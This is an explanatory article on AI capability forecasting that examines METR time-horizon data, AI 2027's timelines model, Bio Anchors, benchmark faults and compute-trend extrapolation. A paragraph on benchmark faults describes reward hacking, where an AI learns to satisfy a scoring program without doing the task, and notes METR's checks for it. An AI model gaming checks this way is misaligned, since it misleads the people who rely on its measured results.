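# Where AI forecasts go wrong: the trend data, the fitted curve, or the assumptions added to them

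## What parts does an AI forecast consist of, and how can each be wrong?

AI forecasts estimate when artificial intelligence will reach a given ability, or how large its effects will be by a given date. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level machines by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Some researchers poll experts, whose answers depend on how the question is worded. A 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. Others extend a measured trend. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report (Bio Anchors) compared the growth of computing power with an estimate of the computation a human-level AI would need, and gave a median of 2050. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, follows AI month by month to superintelligence in 2027 and relies on the growing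 length of the software tasks that AI can complete. The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, reviewed the field's methods in *AI Futures Model* (2025) and judged that extending measured trends has a better record than intuition alone.

### The four parts

A forecast of this kind combines a measurement with three choices made by the forecaster. The same four parts are present when parents use pencil marks on a door frame to predict when their daughter will be tall enough to ride a roller coaster. The marks are the measured series, a quantity recorded over time. If she wore shoes for the last mark, that mark is three centimetres too high. For a child who grows six centimetres a year, this makes the predicted date six months too early.

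The functional form is the type of curve used to extend the series past the last mark. A straight line works well enough for a nine-year-old, but it fails in her late teens, when growth stops, and if extended far enough it predicts a height of three metres. The threshold is the value at which the forecaster considers the milestone reached, here the height on the sign beside the ride. If the parents remember 120 centimetres when the sign requires 140, their forecast will be more than three years too early, even if they measured her carefully. Everything else is a real-world assumption, which people often make without noticing, such as that the park will stay open, the rule will stay the same, and the girl will still want to go.

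In AI the measured series are mostly benchmark scores (results on a standard test), the amount of computation used in training, and prices. The threshold can be wrong because forecasters have to guess which score corresponds to "AI can now do all coding". *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the research document behind AI 2027's dates, states its real-world assumptions at the top: no large catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no slowdown imposed by governments or the companies themselves, and no serious disruption of supply chains. Extending the curve also involves assumptions that are easier to miss. According to the AI Futures Project, a plain extension of the trend leaves out limits on chips, investment, energy and recruitment, which could bend it downwards, and the help that AI gives to AI research, which could bend it upwards.

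### Time horizon, doubling time and effective compute

AI 2027 relies on a data series from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI should succeed with a given probability. METR estimates it by timing skilled people on software tasks and fitting a curve to the AI's successes and failures on the same tasks. An AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours. The AI may finish much faster, since the time horizon measures how hard the task is, not how long the AI can run unattended.

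A measured horizon has to be reported with its success rate. Lifland and Jurkovic note that requiring 80% success instead of 50% shortens the horizon about fivefold. A forecast that uses the 50% horizon in a calculation meant for the 80% one therefore starts more than two doublings too far ahead.

Doubling time is how long an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. With a doubling time of 4.5 months, a 15-minute horizon becomes 30 minutes after 4.5 months and an hour after nine. Ten doublings multiply the starting value by 1,024, which turns 15 minutes into 256 hours. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, growth is superexponential, and the trend reaches long horizons much sooner.

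The other large family of forecasts, which includes Bio Anchors, uses effective compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that developers use to train a model. Better methods let the same number of operations produce a better model, and forecasters call that gain algorithmic progress. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic progress. For example, Tom Davidson wrote in a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy that one operation with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* estimates that computation has recently grown about 3.6 times a year and the efficiency of its use about 3.0 times, so effective compute has grown nearly 11 times a year. Because the two rates are multiplied, an error in either one causes the same percentage error in the yearly growth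 of effective compute, and that error compounds every year.

### The date formula and what each error costs

For exponential growth, the date follows from one line of algebra. After t months a quantity that starts at H0 and doubles every T months has grown to H0 × 2^(t/T). Set this equal to the threshold, H*, take logarithms to base 2, and solve for t:

t = T × log2(H*/H0)

The logarithm counts how many doublings separate today's value from the threshold, and T converts doublings into months.

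Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic published inputs that fit this formula. They were forecasting when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, only much faster and more cheaply. They took the current 80% time horizon to be 15 minutes, the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and set the doubling time in March 2025 at 4.5 months. For the threshold, Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of working time and Lifland chose 10 years, which come to about 250 and 20,000 hours at 2,000 working hours a year.

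Going from 15 minutes to 250 hours is a 1,000-fold increase, or 9.97 doublings. At 4.5 months per doubling, that takes 45 months, until around December 2028. Going from 15 minutes to 20,000 hours is an 80,000-fold increase, or 16.3 doublings, which takes 73 months, until the spring of 2031.

| Inputs | Doublings needed | Months from March 2025 | Change from base case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case: 15 minutes, 4.5-month doubling, 250 hours | 10.0 | 45 | none |
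| Starting value 30 minutes | 9.0 | 40 | 4.5 months earlier |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 10.0 | 35 | 10 months earlier |
| Doubling time 7 months | 10.0 | 70 | 25 months later |
| Threshold 20,000 hours | 16.3 | 73 | 28 months later |
| Threshold 20,000 hours, doubling time 7 months | 16.3 | 114 | 69 months later |

If the starting value is wrong by a factor of two, the forecast date shifts by exactly one doubling time, 4.5 months, wherever the threshold lies. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the physicist who blogs as titotal found such an error in a graph on the AI 2027 website, which placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes when the correct figure was 15. He also objected that the forecasters gave the starting value no uncertainty, although METR's own graph has visible error bars. He called this a smallish problem, which is consistent with the formula.

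Misreading the units can cause a larger error. A reader who takes 1.5 months to mean calendar time rather than working time gets about 1,100 hours instead of 250, which makes the forecast date more than nine months later.

The two published thresholds are 6.3 doublings apart, or 28 months. The two people who chose them worked on the same document with the same data and curve, so the gap comes from a judgement that no measurement could settle at the time. Each was also unsure of his own number. Lifland's 80% range for the threshold ran from one month to 1,200 years, which by the formula is a spread of 62 months in calendar time. He thought six months of real work would be enough, but set his threshold higher because he thought METR's test tasks understate what real work demands. No one can yet check the choice of threshold against METR's series, because METR warns that readings above 16 hours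 are unreliable with its present tasks.

An error in the doubling time, by contrast, multiplies the whole wait, so it shifts the forecast date more when the threshold is further away. METR's data gave a doubling time of about 7 months over 2019 to 2025 and about 3.5 months from 2024 onward, though the faster rate rests on few data points. The lower threshold is 70 months away at the first rate and 35 at the second. Lifland and Jurkovic weighed the two, along with an even faster trend on another coding test, and settled on 4.5 months. Titotal argues that they should have estimated the long-run rate, because a fast year may be a temporary bump like the many in Moore's law, the decades-long growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

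The factors a formula leaves out can matter as much as its inputs. With Lifland's inputs, the formula gives the spring of 2031 for the arrival of the superhuman coder. The full AI 2027 model, with its parameters at their median values and growth still nominally exponential, gave September 2028, two and a half years earlier. The model's date is earlier because of one real-world assumption, that AI would increasingly speed up AI research before the superhuman coder arrived. Two other adjustments make the model's date nearly three months later. It adds about four months for making the coder fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies' unreleased systems are ahead of their public ones.

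### Rerunning a forecast

A natural way to find out why a forecast missed is to replace one input with its later-known value, rerun the original model with everything else unchanged, and see how much of the error disappears.

In a survey by the research group Epoch AI, 421 people made predictions about AI in 2025. The median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualized revenue by the end of that year, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The organisers had supplied a starting value of $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of it dated from August 2024, and by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents had written that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the corrected value gives $19.2 billion, while applying the 3.4-fold growth implied by the median answer gives about $21.8 billion. The stale starting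 value therefore explains about a fifth to two-fifths of the shortfall in dollars. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew about 4.8-fold and few respondents had expected such a steep increase.

When several inputs are wrong, rerunning the forecast can't cleanly divide the error among them, because the inputs interact. Suppose a forecaster published the base case in the table, but the last row turned out to be right, with a 7-month doubling time and a 20,000-hour threshold. The forecast would be off by 69 months. Correcting only the doubling time removes 25 months of that error, and correcting only the threshold removes 28. The remaining 16 months come from the two errors together, because the longer doubling time also applies to the extra doublings needed to reach the higher threshold. The error attributed to the threshold is therefore 44 months if the forecaster corrects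 the doubling time first, but 28 months if the forecaster corrects the threshold first.

The effects of individual changes to a forecast rarely sum to the total change in its result. When Lifland revised his model in May 2025, he listed the effect of each change separately. For the time-horizon version, the listed effects sum to 21 months, but the median moved by 18 months. He attributed the difference to random variation between simulation runs, but interactions between the changes could also produce such a gap.

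The other weakness is that a rerun holds the remaining inputs fixed, when the forecaster might not have. Someone who had known the true growth rate in advance, and found that it produced a startling date, might have raised the threshold until the date looked reasonable. The final date may depend as much on the forecaster's sense of what is plausible as on any single parameter. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project ran into this problem in December 2025. He replaced the superexponential curve in his model with an exponential one and kept everything else fixed, which moved the date for fully automated coding five years later, to 2034. He then doubted that he should keep everything else fixed, because a different curve changed his reading of what a given time horizon means.

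A few months later he changed two inputs together. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he cut his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 after new measurements, and his threshold from three years to one because a new model had impressed him. Rerunning the older forecast with only the new doubling time would leave out the change in threshold, which by the formula moves the forecast by about six months. Reruns are therefore most reliable when the forecast's error is large and one input accounts for most of it.

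### Wrong or unlucky, too early or too late

A forecast of this kind is a spread of probabilities, though newspapers usually quote only one year. The first time-horizon model for AI 2027 gave 2026 as the most likely year for a superhuman coder to arrive, August 2027 as the median, and October 2025 to 2039 as the 80% range. The most likely year is earlier than the median because the distribution has a long tail of late dates. If a superhuman coder arrived in 2035, that would be about eight years after the median but still within the range. The AI 2027 story describes a path that its authors found plausible, and titotal, a critic of the model, acknowledges that none of them had 2027 as their median year.

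A forecast is unlucky when the forecaster correctly gave an outcome a small probability and it happened anyway. It is wrong when the probabilities were bad. One outcome is rarely enough to tell which happened, but many independent forecasts can be. If the forecasts are sound, about one in five outcomes should fall outside an 80% range, and six or more misses out of ten would happen by bad luck less than 1% of the time. AI forecasts are far from independent, however. Many use the same METR series or the same estimate of algorithmic progress, so one bad input can make a dozen of them wrong at once, and those dozen failures may be little more evidence of bad forecasting than a single failure.

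Vague wording makes the judgement even harder. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* raises the question of what probability the AI company Anthropic gives its prediction, since phrases such as "we expect" suggest more than 50% and other statements do not. A miss would be strong evidence of a bad method if Anthropic meant 95%, but unsurprising if it meant 55%.

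The direction of an error needs recording too. A forecast date is too early if the starting value is too high, the doubling time too short or the threshold too low, or if the forecaster ignored something that slows progress. The reverse errors make it too late. Forecasting too low a value for a given date is equivalent to forecasting too late a date for a given value, so the revenue forecasters in the 2025 survey, whose estimates were too low, were in effect too late. The same people were too early on public opinion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of the year, but the figure was about 0.6%.

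Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. With a threshold of 20,000 hours and a doubling time of 2.75 months, the formula gives 45 months, the same as in the base case. A forecast could therefore give the right month even if its threshold were wrong by a factor of 80.

A forecast date that is too early is shown to be wrong when it passes without the event, but one that is too late can seem plausible for decades unless someone checks the forecast's inputs. Bio Anchors can already be faulted without waiting until 2050, because effective compute has grown much faster than Cotra assumed.

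## How accurate are the benchmark and time-horizon curves?

AI 2027 took its starting value and most of its evidence on doubling time from METR's time-horizon series, so errors in that series carried into the forecast date. As the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a time horizon is a statistical estimate. It depends on which tasks METR chose, how long people took to complete them, and which curve METR fitted to the results.

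### How METR builds the series

METR introduced its second task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. Of its 228 tasks, 66 are single steps that take a person one to 30 seconds, 157 are software tasks from HCAST that take about a minute to 30 hours, and five are AI research problems from RE-Bench that take eight hours or more. The newsletter Understanding AI describes one long task, which is to speed up a tool for trade executions by writing custom code for graphics chips, without changing what the tool does. Programmers need about eight hours for it. A program scores every attempt as a pass or a fail, so the suite contains only work that a program can check.

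METR measures the length of a task by timing paid engineers, usually about four per task, and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. This gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and nine hours is three hours, while the ordinary average is five. For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few valid successes and used an expert's estimate instead.

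Each AI then attempts each task several times, typically six to eight. METR fits a logistic curve, a falling S-shape, to the results of each AI separately. If t is the length of a task, the curve gives the chance of success as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fitting program finds the two unknowns, h and β. When task length t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

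Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These imply a β of about 0.6. With these values, the formula gives a 98% chance of success on a one-minute task, 91% on a 15-minute task and 37% on a 30-hour task, the longest in the suite. The 50% horizon is about ten times the 80% horizon, twice the ratio that Lifland and Jurkovic used.

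An AI's chance of success can vary widely among tasks whose length matches its 50% horizon. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian measured the same tendency across 26 AIs. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of attempts at one task by one AI were all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if repeated attempts were independent. Running an AI eight times on one task therefore gives much less information than running it once on eight tasks, and the accuracy of the series depends mainly on the number of tasks.

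### METR's error analysis

In March 2026, after finding a mistake in its fitting program, METR published an analysis of its own errors. It judged the choice of tasks to be the largest source of uncertainty. About 230 tasks have to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, so the result at any given length depends on a handful of them. To estimate this uncertainty, METR repeatedly draws task families, tasks and attempts at random from its data, refits the curve and records how much the horizon changes. The 95% confidence interval often extends from half the estimated horizon to double it.

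A few tasks can change a time-horizon estimate a lot. METR keeps about 85% of its suite private, and for most AIs, leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by only 5 to 10%. For Opus 4.6, it cut the horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from four RE-Bench problems, on which Opus 4.5, the previous model, had success rates between 0% and 50% and Opus 4.6 had rates between 86% and 100%. METR concluded that the drop probably showed how noisy a small set of tasks can be. Leaked solutions would also explain the pattern, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorised answers. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at optimisation, which RE-Bench problems require.

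Time-horizon estimates also depend on the shape of the curve fitted to success rates. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, yet AIs sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial. These failures make the fitted slope shallower, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. When METR changed every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI best predicted results on tasks held out of the fit.

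METR was least sure about the human timings. It compared repeated timings of the same task and found that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of the true length. For expert estimates, the factor is four. Averaging several attempts reduces the error but doesn't remove a bias among the longest tasks. Any tasks with timings that are too long by chance will be overrepresented there, so strong AIs get credit for tasks that are shorter than their labels. Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. METR also added artificial noise to the timings and extrapolated from the effect on horizons to estimate what they would be with no noise. This suggested a reduction of about 30% for the strongest AIs, though METR could not rule out anything from 0 to 60%.

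The mistake that prompted the analysis was a regularization term, a penalty on steep slopes that statisticians add to prevent extreme fits. It made every curve slightly too shallow. This lowered the 50% horizons of weak AIs and raised those of strong ones, which made growth look a little faster than it was. When METR removed the term on March 3, 2026, recent 50% horizons dropped by up to 20%.

Most of the alternative analyses METR tried lowered recent 50% horizons, though the new estimates generally stayed inside the published intervals. Combining several changes can shift an estimate substantially. For example, using only private tasks and adjusting for timing noise, while keeping the same logistic curve, gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the published figure.

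METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AIs by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption, estimated each task's difficulty from the AIs' results, and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AIs. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both look the same on METR's graph. Nguyen and Fithian's version predicted held-out results better than METR's logistic formula. It changed the horizons of AIs in the 2-to-15-minute range most, moving some outside METR's 95% intervals. They did not dispute the exponential growth, and when they plotted each AI's estimated ability directly, without converting it into human time, the points almost matched METR's after rescaling.

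### Saturation

A test can't separate the best systems from one another once they pass nearly everything on it. METR's suite was close to that point within weeks of its expansion. In its February 2026 progress report, METR called Time Horizon 1.1 nearly saturated and said it would need longer tasks to continue. In March, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Bio Anchors and now works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite, so no task result could confirm or exclude it.

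The width comes from the logistic formula. METR needs many tasks both shorter and longer than the point where success falls to 50% to locate it. When the horizon is 12 hours, nearly all the tasks are shorter than that, and the estimate beyond them depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and put its warning about longer readings on the graph. Few tasks in the suite last 16 hours or more. Writing more is expensive because METR has to pay several skilled people to spend days on each task and can only use the times of those who succeed.

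Mythos was the last point on METR's old time-horizon graph. METR replaced the graph on November 20, 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which also concludes that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. METR had found a doubling time of 3.5 months for the period from 2024 onward, so the faster trend has continued past the point where the old task suite stopped being informative.

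The new suite reduces the saturation problem but is somewhat less precise. METR can repeatedly time people on a ten-minute task, but for tasks of a week or more it has to use estimates, which its March analysis found to be less accurate than timings. The open-ended tasks also depend on human scoring. For example, METR asked AIs to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful.

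### Wrong answers, leaks and selective reporting

METR checks its tasks more carefully than most test makers do, so the faults common to benchmarks are easier to see in SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard measure of coding ability. It consists of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The AI writes a fix, which is checked by running the project's own tests. OpenAI released this version in 2024, after software developers had reviewed the original SWE-bench to remove unfair problems.

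Many unfair problems got through the screening for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would no longer report scores on it and urged other developers to stop too. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that AIs often failed and found that at least 59% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. An AI that fixed every bug correctly but failed all the problems with faulty tests would score about 84%. OpenAI also found that the leading AIs it tested could reproduce the original human fix or details of the problem's wording for some tasks, which suggests that they had seen those tasks in training.

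Faulty tests and leaked answers distort a trend in opposite directions. Faulty tests limit the score an AI can earn honestly, so progress appears to slow near that limit even if ability is growing as fast as before. Leaked answers raise scores without any gain in ability, and can push them above the limit. A forecaster who sees only the score cannot tell how much each fault has changed it. In August 2025, in a comment on *tdko's Shortform* (2025) on LessWrong, Aaron Staley noted that the best score was about 75%, while AI 2027 had forecast 85% by the end of the month. A perfect programmer who passed none of the faulty tests would have scored slightly below 85%, so the benchmark's faults may explain part of the miss.

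Selective reporting affects both benchmark and time-horizon curves. Developers choose which test results to publish with a new model, and they tend to pick tests on which it does well. METR is independent, but it has limited staff and warns readers not to treat its graph as a complete record. In August 2026 its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a measurement. Such gaps can make the best available performance look lower than it is until METR tests the next strong model, and the trend then appears to jump.

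Even when no answers leak, developers can also raise a score by training on problems that resemble those in the test. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from automatic rewards, works best where a program can check the answer, as it can for all of METR's older tasks. An AI may learn to satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models and keywords to search its runs for reward hacking, and several people review the suspicious runs before it publishes a result.

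### The case against the METR graph

In *Against the METR graph* (January 2026), Nathan Witkin argued that the graph has so many flaws that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from it. He mostly criticized how METR timed humans on the tasks. The first version of the suite had 97 HCAST tasks with 286 successful timings, about three per task. METR recruited the engineers it timed mainly through its employees' professional networks. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so slower work earned more. It also offered a speed bonus, but only to the fastest person on each task.

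Witkin also collected evidence from METR's papers that the recorded times are too long. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. On issues from METR's own code base, the engineers who maintained the code finished 5 to 18 times faster than the hired engineers. Witkin reasoned that if the right comparison is with an expert who knows the project, an AI with a five-hour horizon might be doing what such an expert does in one hour.

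A common defence is that an error affecting all timings equally does not change the doubling time. METR's original paper argued that even if its measurements were off by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead to AIs doing days or weeks of work within a decade. Witkin replied that the errors are not equal, because a one-minute task takes nearly everyone about a minute, while a specialist might do a ten-hour task in a fraction of the recorded time. Correct timings would then shorten long tasks proportionally more than short ones, and growth would be slower than METR reports. He added that METR's confidence intervals omit this uncertainty because they treat the human times as exact.

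METR did not comment on Witkin's essay before Transformer published it. METR's (2026) note on the limitations of time horizons, dated January 22, covers some of the same ground. In it, METR acknowledges that top engineers would be faster than its hired professionals, and that different conventions for human times could change the horizon by a factor of more than 1.25, but maintains that its choices were reasonable and that consistency mattered most. On its main page, METR now advises readers to think of a two-hour task as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. METR also tested other fields and found similar exponential trends at different absolute levels. Witkin objected in the comments on Transformer that the series for other fields have many of the same faults, and that annotators guessed many of their task lengths.

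In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted on November 29, 2026, the LessWrong author ErnestScribbler (2026) tested the criticism of the intervals by recalculating the series with the uncertainty in human times included. The confidence intervals widened by 14%, far less than Witkin had expected. If all the human times were wrong by the typical difference between one person and another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

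One correction counts against Witkin's argument. METR ignores failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But if someone gives up after six hours, the task would have taken them longer than six hours, so leaving out the attempt makes the task look shorter than it is. When ErnestScribbler took the failures into account, the horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

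Witkin is right that METR's hours are a poor guide to what an expert could do in the same time. The analysis gives much less support to his conclusion that the graph is useless, because a forecast depends far more on the doubling time than on the exact number of hours, and the doubling time has held up in every recalculation so far. His argument about compression at the top of the scale is still unresolved. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, that could also change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

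### Could these errors explain a miss of several years?

The table uses the date formula to turn errors in the starting value into months, with the 4.5-month doubling time of the base case.

| Error in the horizon | Size | Shift in the forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| Regularization mistake | 20% | 1.4 months |
| Different success curve | 35% | 2.8 months |
| Public tasks left out (Opus 4.6) | 40% | 3.3 months |
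| Typical confidence interval | factor of 2 | 4.5 months |
| Shared error in human times | factor of 2.3 | 5.4 months |
| METR's hypothetical worst case | factor of 10 | 15 months |
| Project maintainers' speed, upper end | factor of 18 | 19 months |

The first three errors make a forecast too early because they inflate the starting value. The confidence interval and the shared error in human times can make it too early or too late. The different success curves that lower the 50% horizon by 35% can also double the 80% horizon. A forecast that starts from the 50% horizon would then be 2.8 months too early, but one that starts from the 80% horizon, as the base case does, would be up to 4.5 months too late.

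Every error in the table is less than two years. A 10% error in the doubling time adds only about 4.5 months over the ten doublings of the base case and about seven months over the 16 doublings needed to reach Lifland's higher threshold.

An error in the latest reading can distort a forecast more, because forecasters use that reading twice, as the starting value and as the end of the trend that gives the doubling time. Suppose a forecaster draws a line from a model released two years ago to the newest one, whose reading should be 40% lower. The true doubling time is then 5.2 months instead of 4.5, more doublings remain, and the milestone arrives 11 months later than forecast. If the line covers only one year, the true doubling time is 6.2 months and the milestone arrives 22 months late. Fitting the trend to many models reduces the effect, but forecasters who rely on the faster recent rate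 have fewer models to fit, and METR measured the recent horizons least precisely.

The compression Witkin argues for could cause an even larger error. If METR's times are correct for one-minute tasks but its ten-hour tasks take only two hours, with the error growing steadily in between, the doubling time rises from 4.5 months to 6.0. The base-case date then moves 15 months later, even if the starting value and threshold stay the same. If the ten-hour tasks took one-eighteenth of their recorded time, the doubling time would be 8.2 months and the date would be three years later. That assumption is extreme, since the 18-fold figure comes from people working on their own code. The bias that ErnestScribbler could not test would have the opposite effect. If stronger engineers did the harder tasks, METR's times for long tasks are too short, the true growth is faster, and forecasts based on METR's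 times are too late.

Forecasters also choose thresholds far longer than any task METR has timed. The longest task in Time Horizon 1.1 takes 30 hours. Jurkovic's threshold of 250 hours is three doublings beyond that, and Lifland's 20,000 hours is more than nine, over half of the doublings between 15 minutes and his threshold. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks that long should get harder for AIs at the same steady rate as shorter ones. Another stretch where difficulty barely rises with length, like the one between 2 and 30 minutes, would cover almost four doublings. If AIs crossed it nearly at once, the forecast date would come about a year and a half earlier. A stretch where difficulty rises unusually fast would delay the date.

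## How accurate are the trends in computing power and AI prices?

Bio Anchors and similar forecasts start from training compute instead of time horizons. Others use the falling price of AI to predict when it will replace paid work. Compute seems to be a more reliable measure than a test score, because an arithmetic operation is the same in 2026 as in 2012. But AI companies often don't publish how much compute they used, so outsiders have to estimate it.

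### Estimating a training run from outside

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, describes two main methods of estimating how much computation was used to train a model. The first multiplies the number of chips, the time they ran, their top speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. OpenAI reported that its 2020 image model, ImageGPT, took about 2,500 days of work by one Nvidia V100 chip. A V100 can perform 125 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second with 16-bit numbers, which Epoch AI assumed it used. Chips in large training runs typically reach only 30 to 50% of their top speed, because they wait for memory and for each other. The total is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP at 30% of top speed and 1.35 × 10^22 at 50%.

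The second method counts the operations directly. For most language models, the total is about 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. Processing a token takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes four more. Epoch AI prefers this method because it doesn't require guessing how busy the chips were.

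The two methods agree well when the information is good. For AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, OpenAI got 0.0058 petaflop/s-days from the hardware and 0.0054 from counting operations. (A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.) Other cases needed more guesswork. Google's production translation system had used 100 to 1,000 times more data than the version in its published paper, but had gone through the data once instead of ten times. The right adjustment could therefore have been anything from 10 to 100, and OpenAI multiplied its estimate by the square root of 1,000, or about 32.

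When a company reveals almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI can estimate the model's compute from its benchmark scores. It fits a curve to models with known compute and finds the amount that would normally produce the new model's scores. Epoch AI warns against using these estimates to study how compute affects scores, because the estimates are themselves based on scores.

Epoch AI gives its estimates of training compute a 90% range that depends on how reliable they are: within a factor of three for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. Its estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time. If compute grows fivefold a year, these ranges equal about 8, 17 and 26 months of growth in either direction.

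### OpenAI's 2018 trend line

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) plotted 15 training runs, from AlexNet to DeepMind's 2017 game-playing systems, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. Compute in the largest runs had grown more than 300,000-fold in about five years. It doubled every 3.4 months, compared with about every two years for AI systems before 2012.

OpenAI aimed to estimate the computing power used in each training run to within a factor of two or three, and errors of that size could not have changed the slope of the trend much. Even if the AlexNet estimate were three times too low and the AlphaGo Zero estimate three times too high, the doubling time would be 4.1 months.

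The choice of runs mattered more. DeepMind's AlphaGo Master, from January 2017, used about 22 times as much compute as any earlier system, and AlphaGo Zero doubled that in October. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were at the end of OpenAI's line, where a point most affects the slope. A larger set of 31 models from the same years gives a doubling time of 3.7 months (range 2.8 to 6.2). Without the seven largest-scale models in that set, the doubling time is 4.5 months.

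OpenAI made no forecast for 2025, but wrote that cost would eventually limit the trend and that it would be a mistake to be confident of a stop in the short term. Greg Brockman of OpenAI went further, telling a US House of Representatives hearing that the company expected the growth to continue for another five years. Two months after OpenAI's post, Carey (2018) calculated in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that companies could not afford this. AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, and the cost of the largest run was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, even after allowing for cheaper hardware. At that rate, a single run would cost $20 billion, roughly a year's research budget at Amazon or Google, within 3.5 to 4.5 years, and $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, within five or six.

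Extending the trend to February 2025 shows how far off it would have been. AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. At one doubling every 3.4 months, compute would have doubled about 26 times in the 88 months from October 2017 to February 2025, giving a training run of 10^31 FLOP. On Carey's assumptions about hardware prices, that run would cost between $9 trillion and $150 trillion.

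Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's trend would have passed that level in the middle of 2020, more than four and a half years too early. The largest training run that Epoch AI had listed by July 2026 was for xAI's later model, Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's trend, extrapolated to February 2025, is 20,000 times higher than even that, or about 14 doublings.

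The table reruns the extrapolation with one correction at a time, starting from AlphaGo Zero in each case.

| Correction | Forecast for February 2025 (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None: 3.4-month doubling | 1 × 10^31 | 20,000 |
| 3.7-month doubling, from 31 models | 2 × 10^30 | 4,600 |
| 4.5-month doubling, without the largest-scale models | 1 × 10^29 | 250 |
| 3.4-month doubling until a run costs $20 billion, then growth from cheaper hardware only | 1 × 10^27 to 2 × 10^28 | 3 to 44 |

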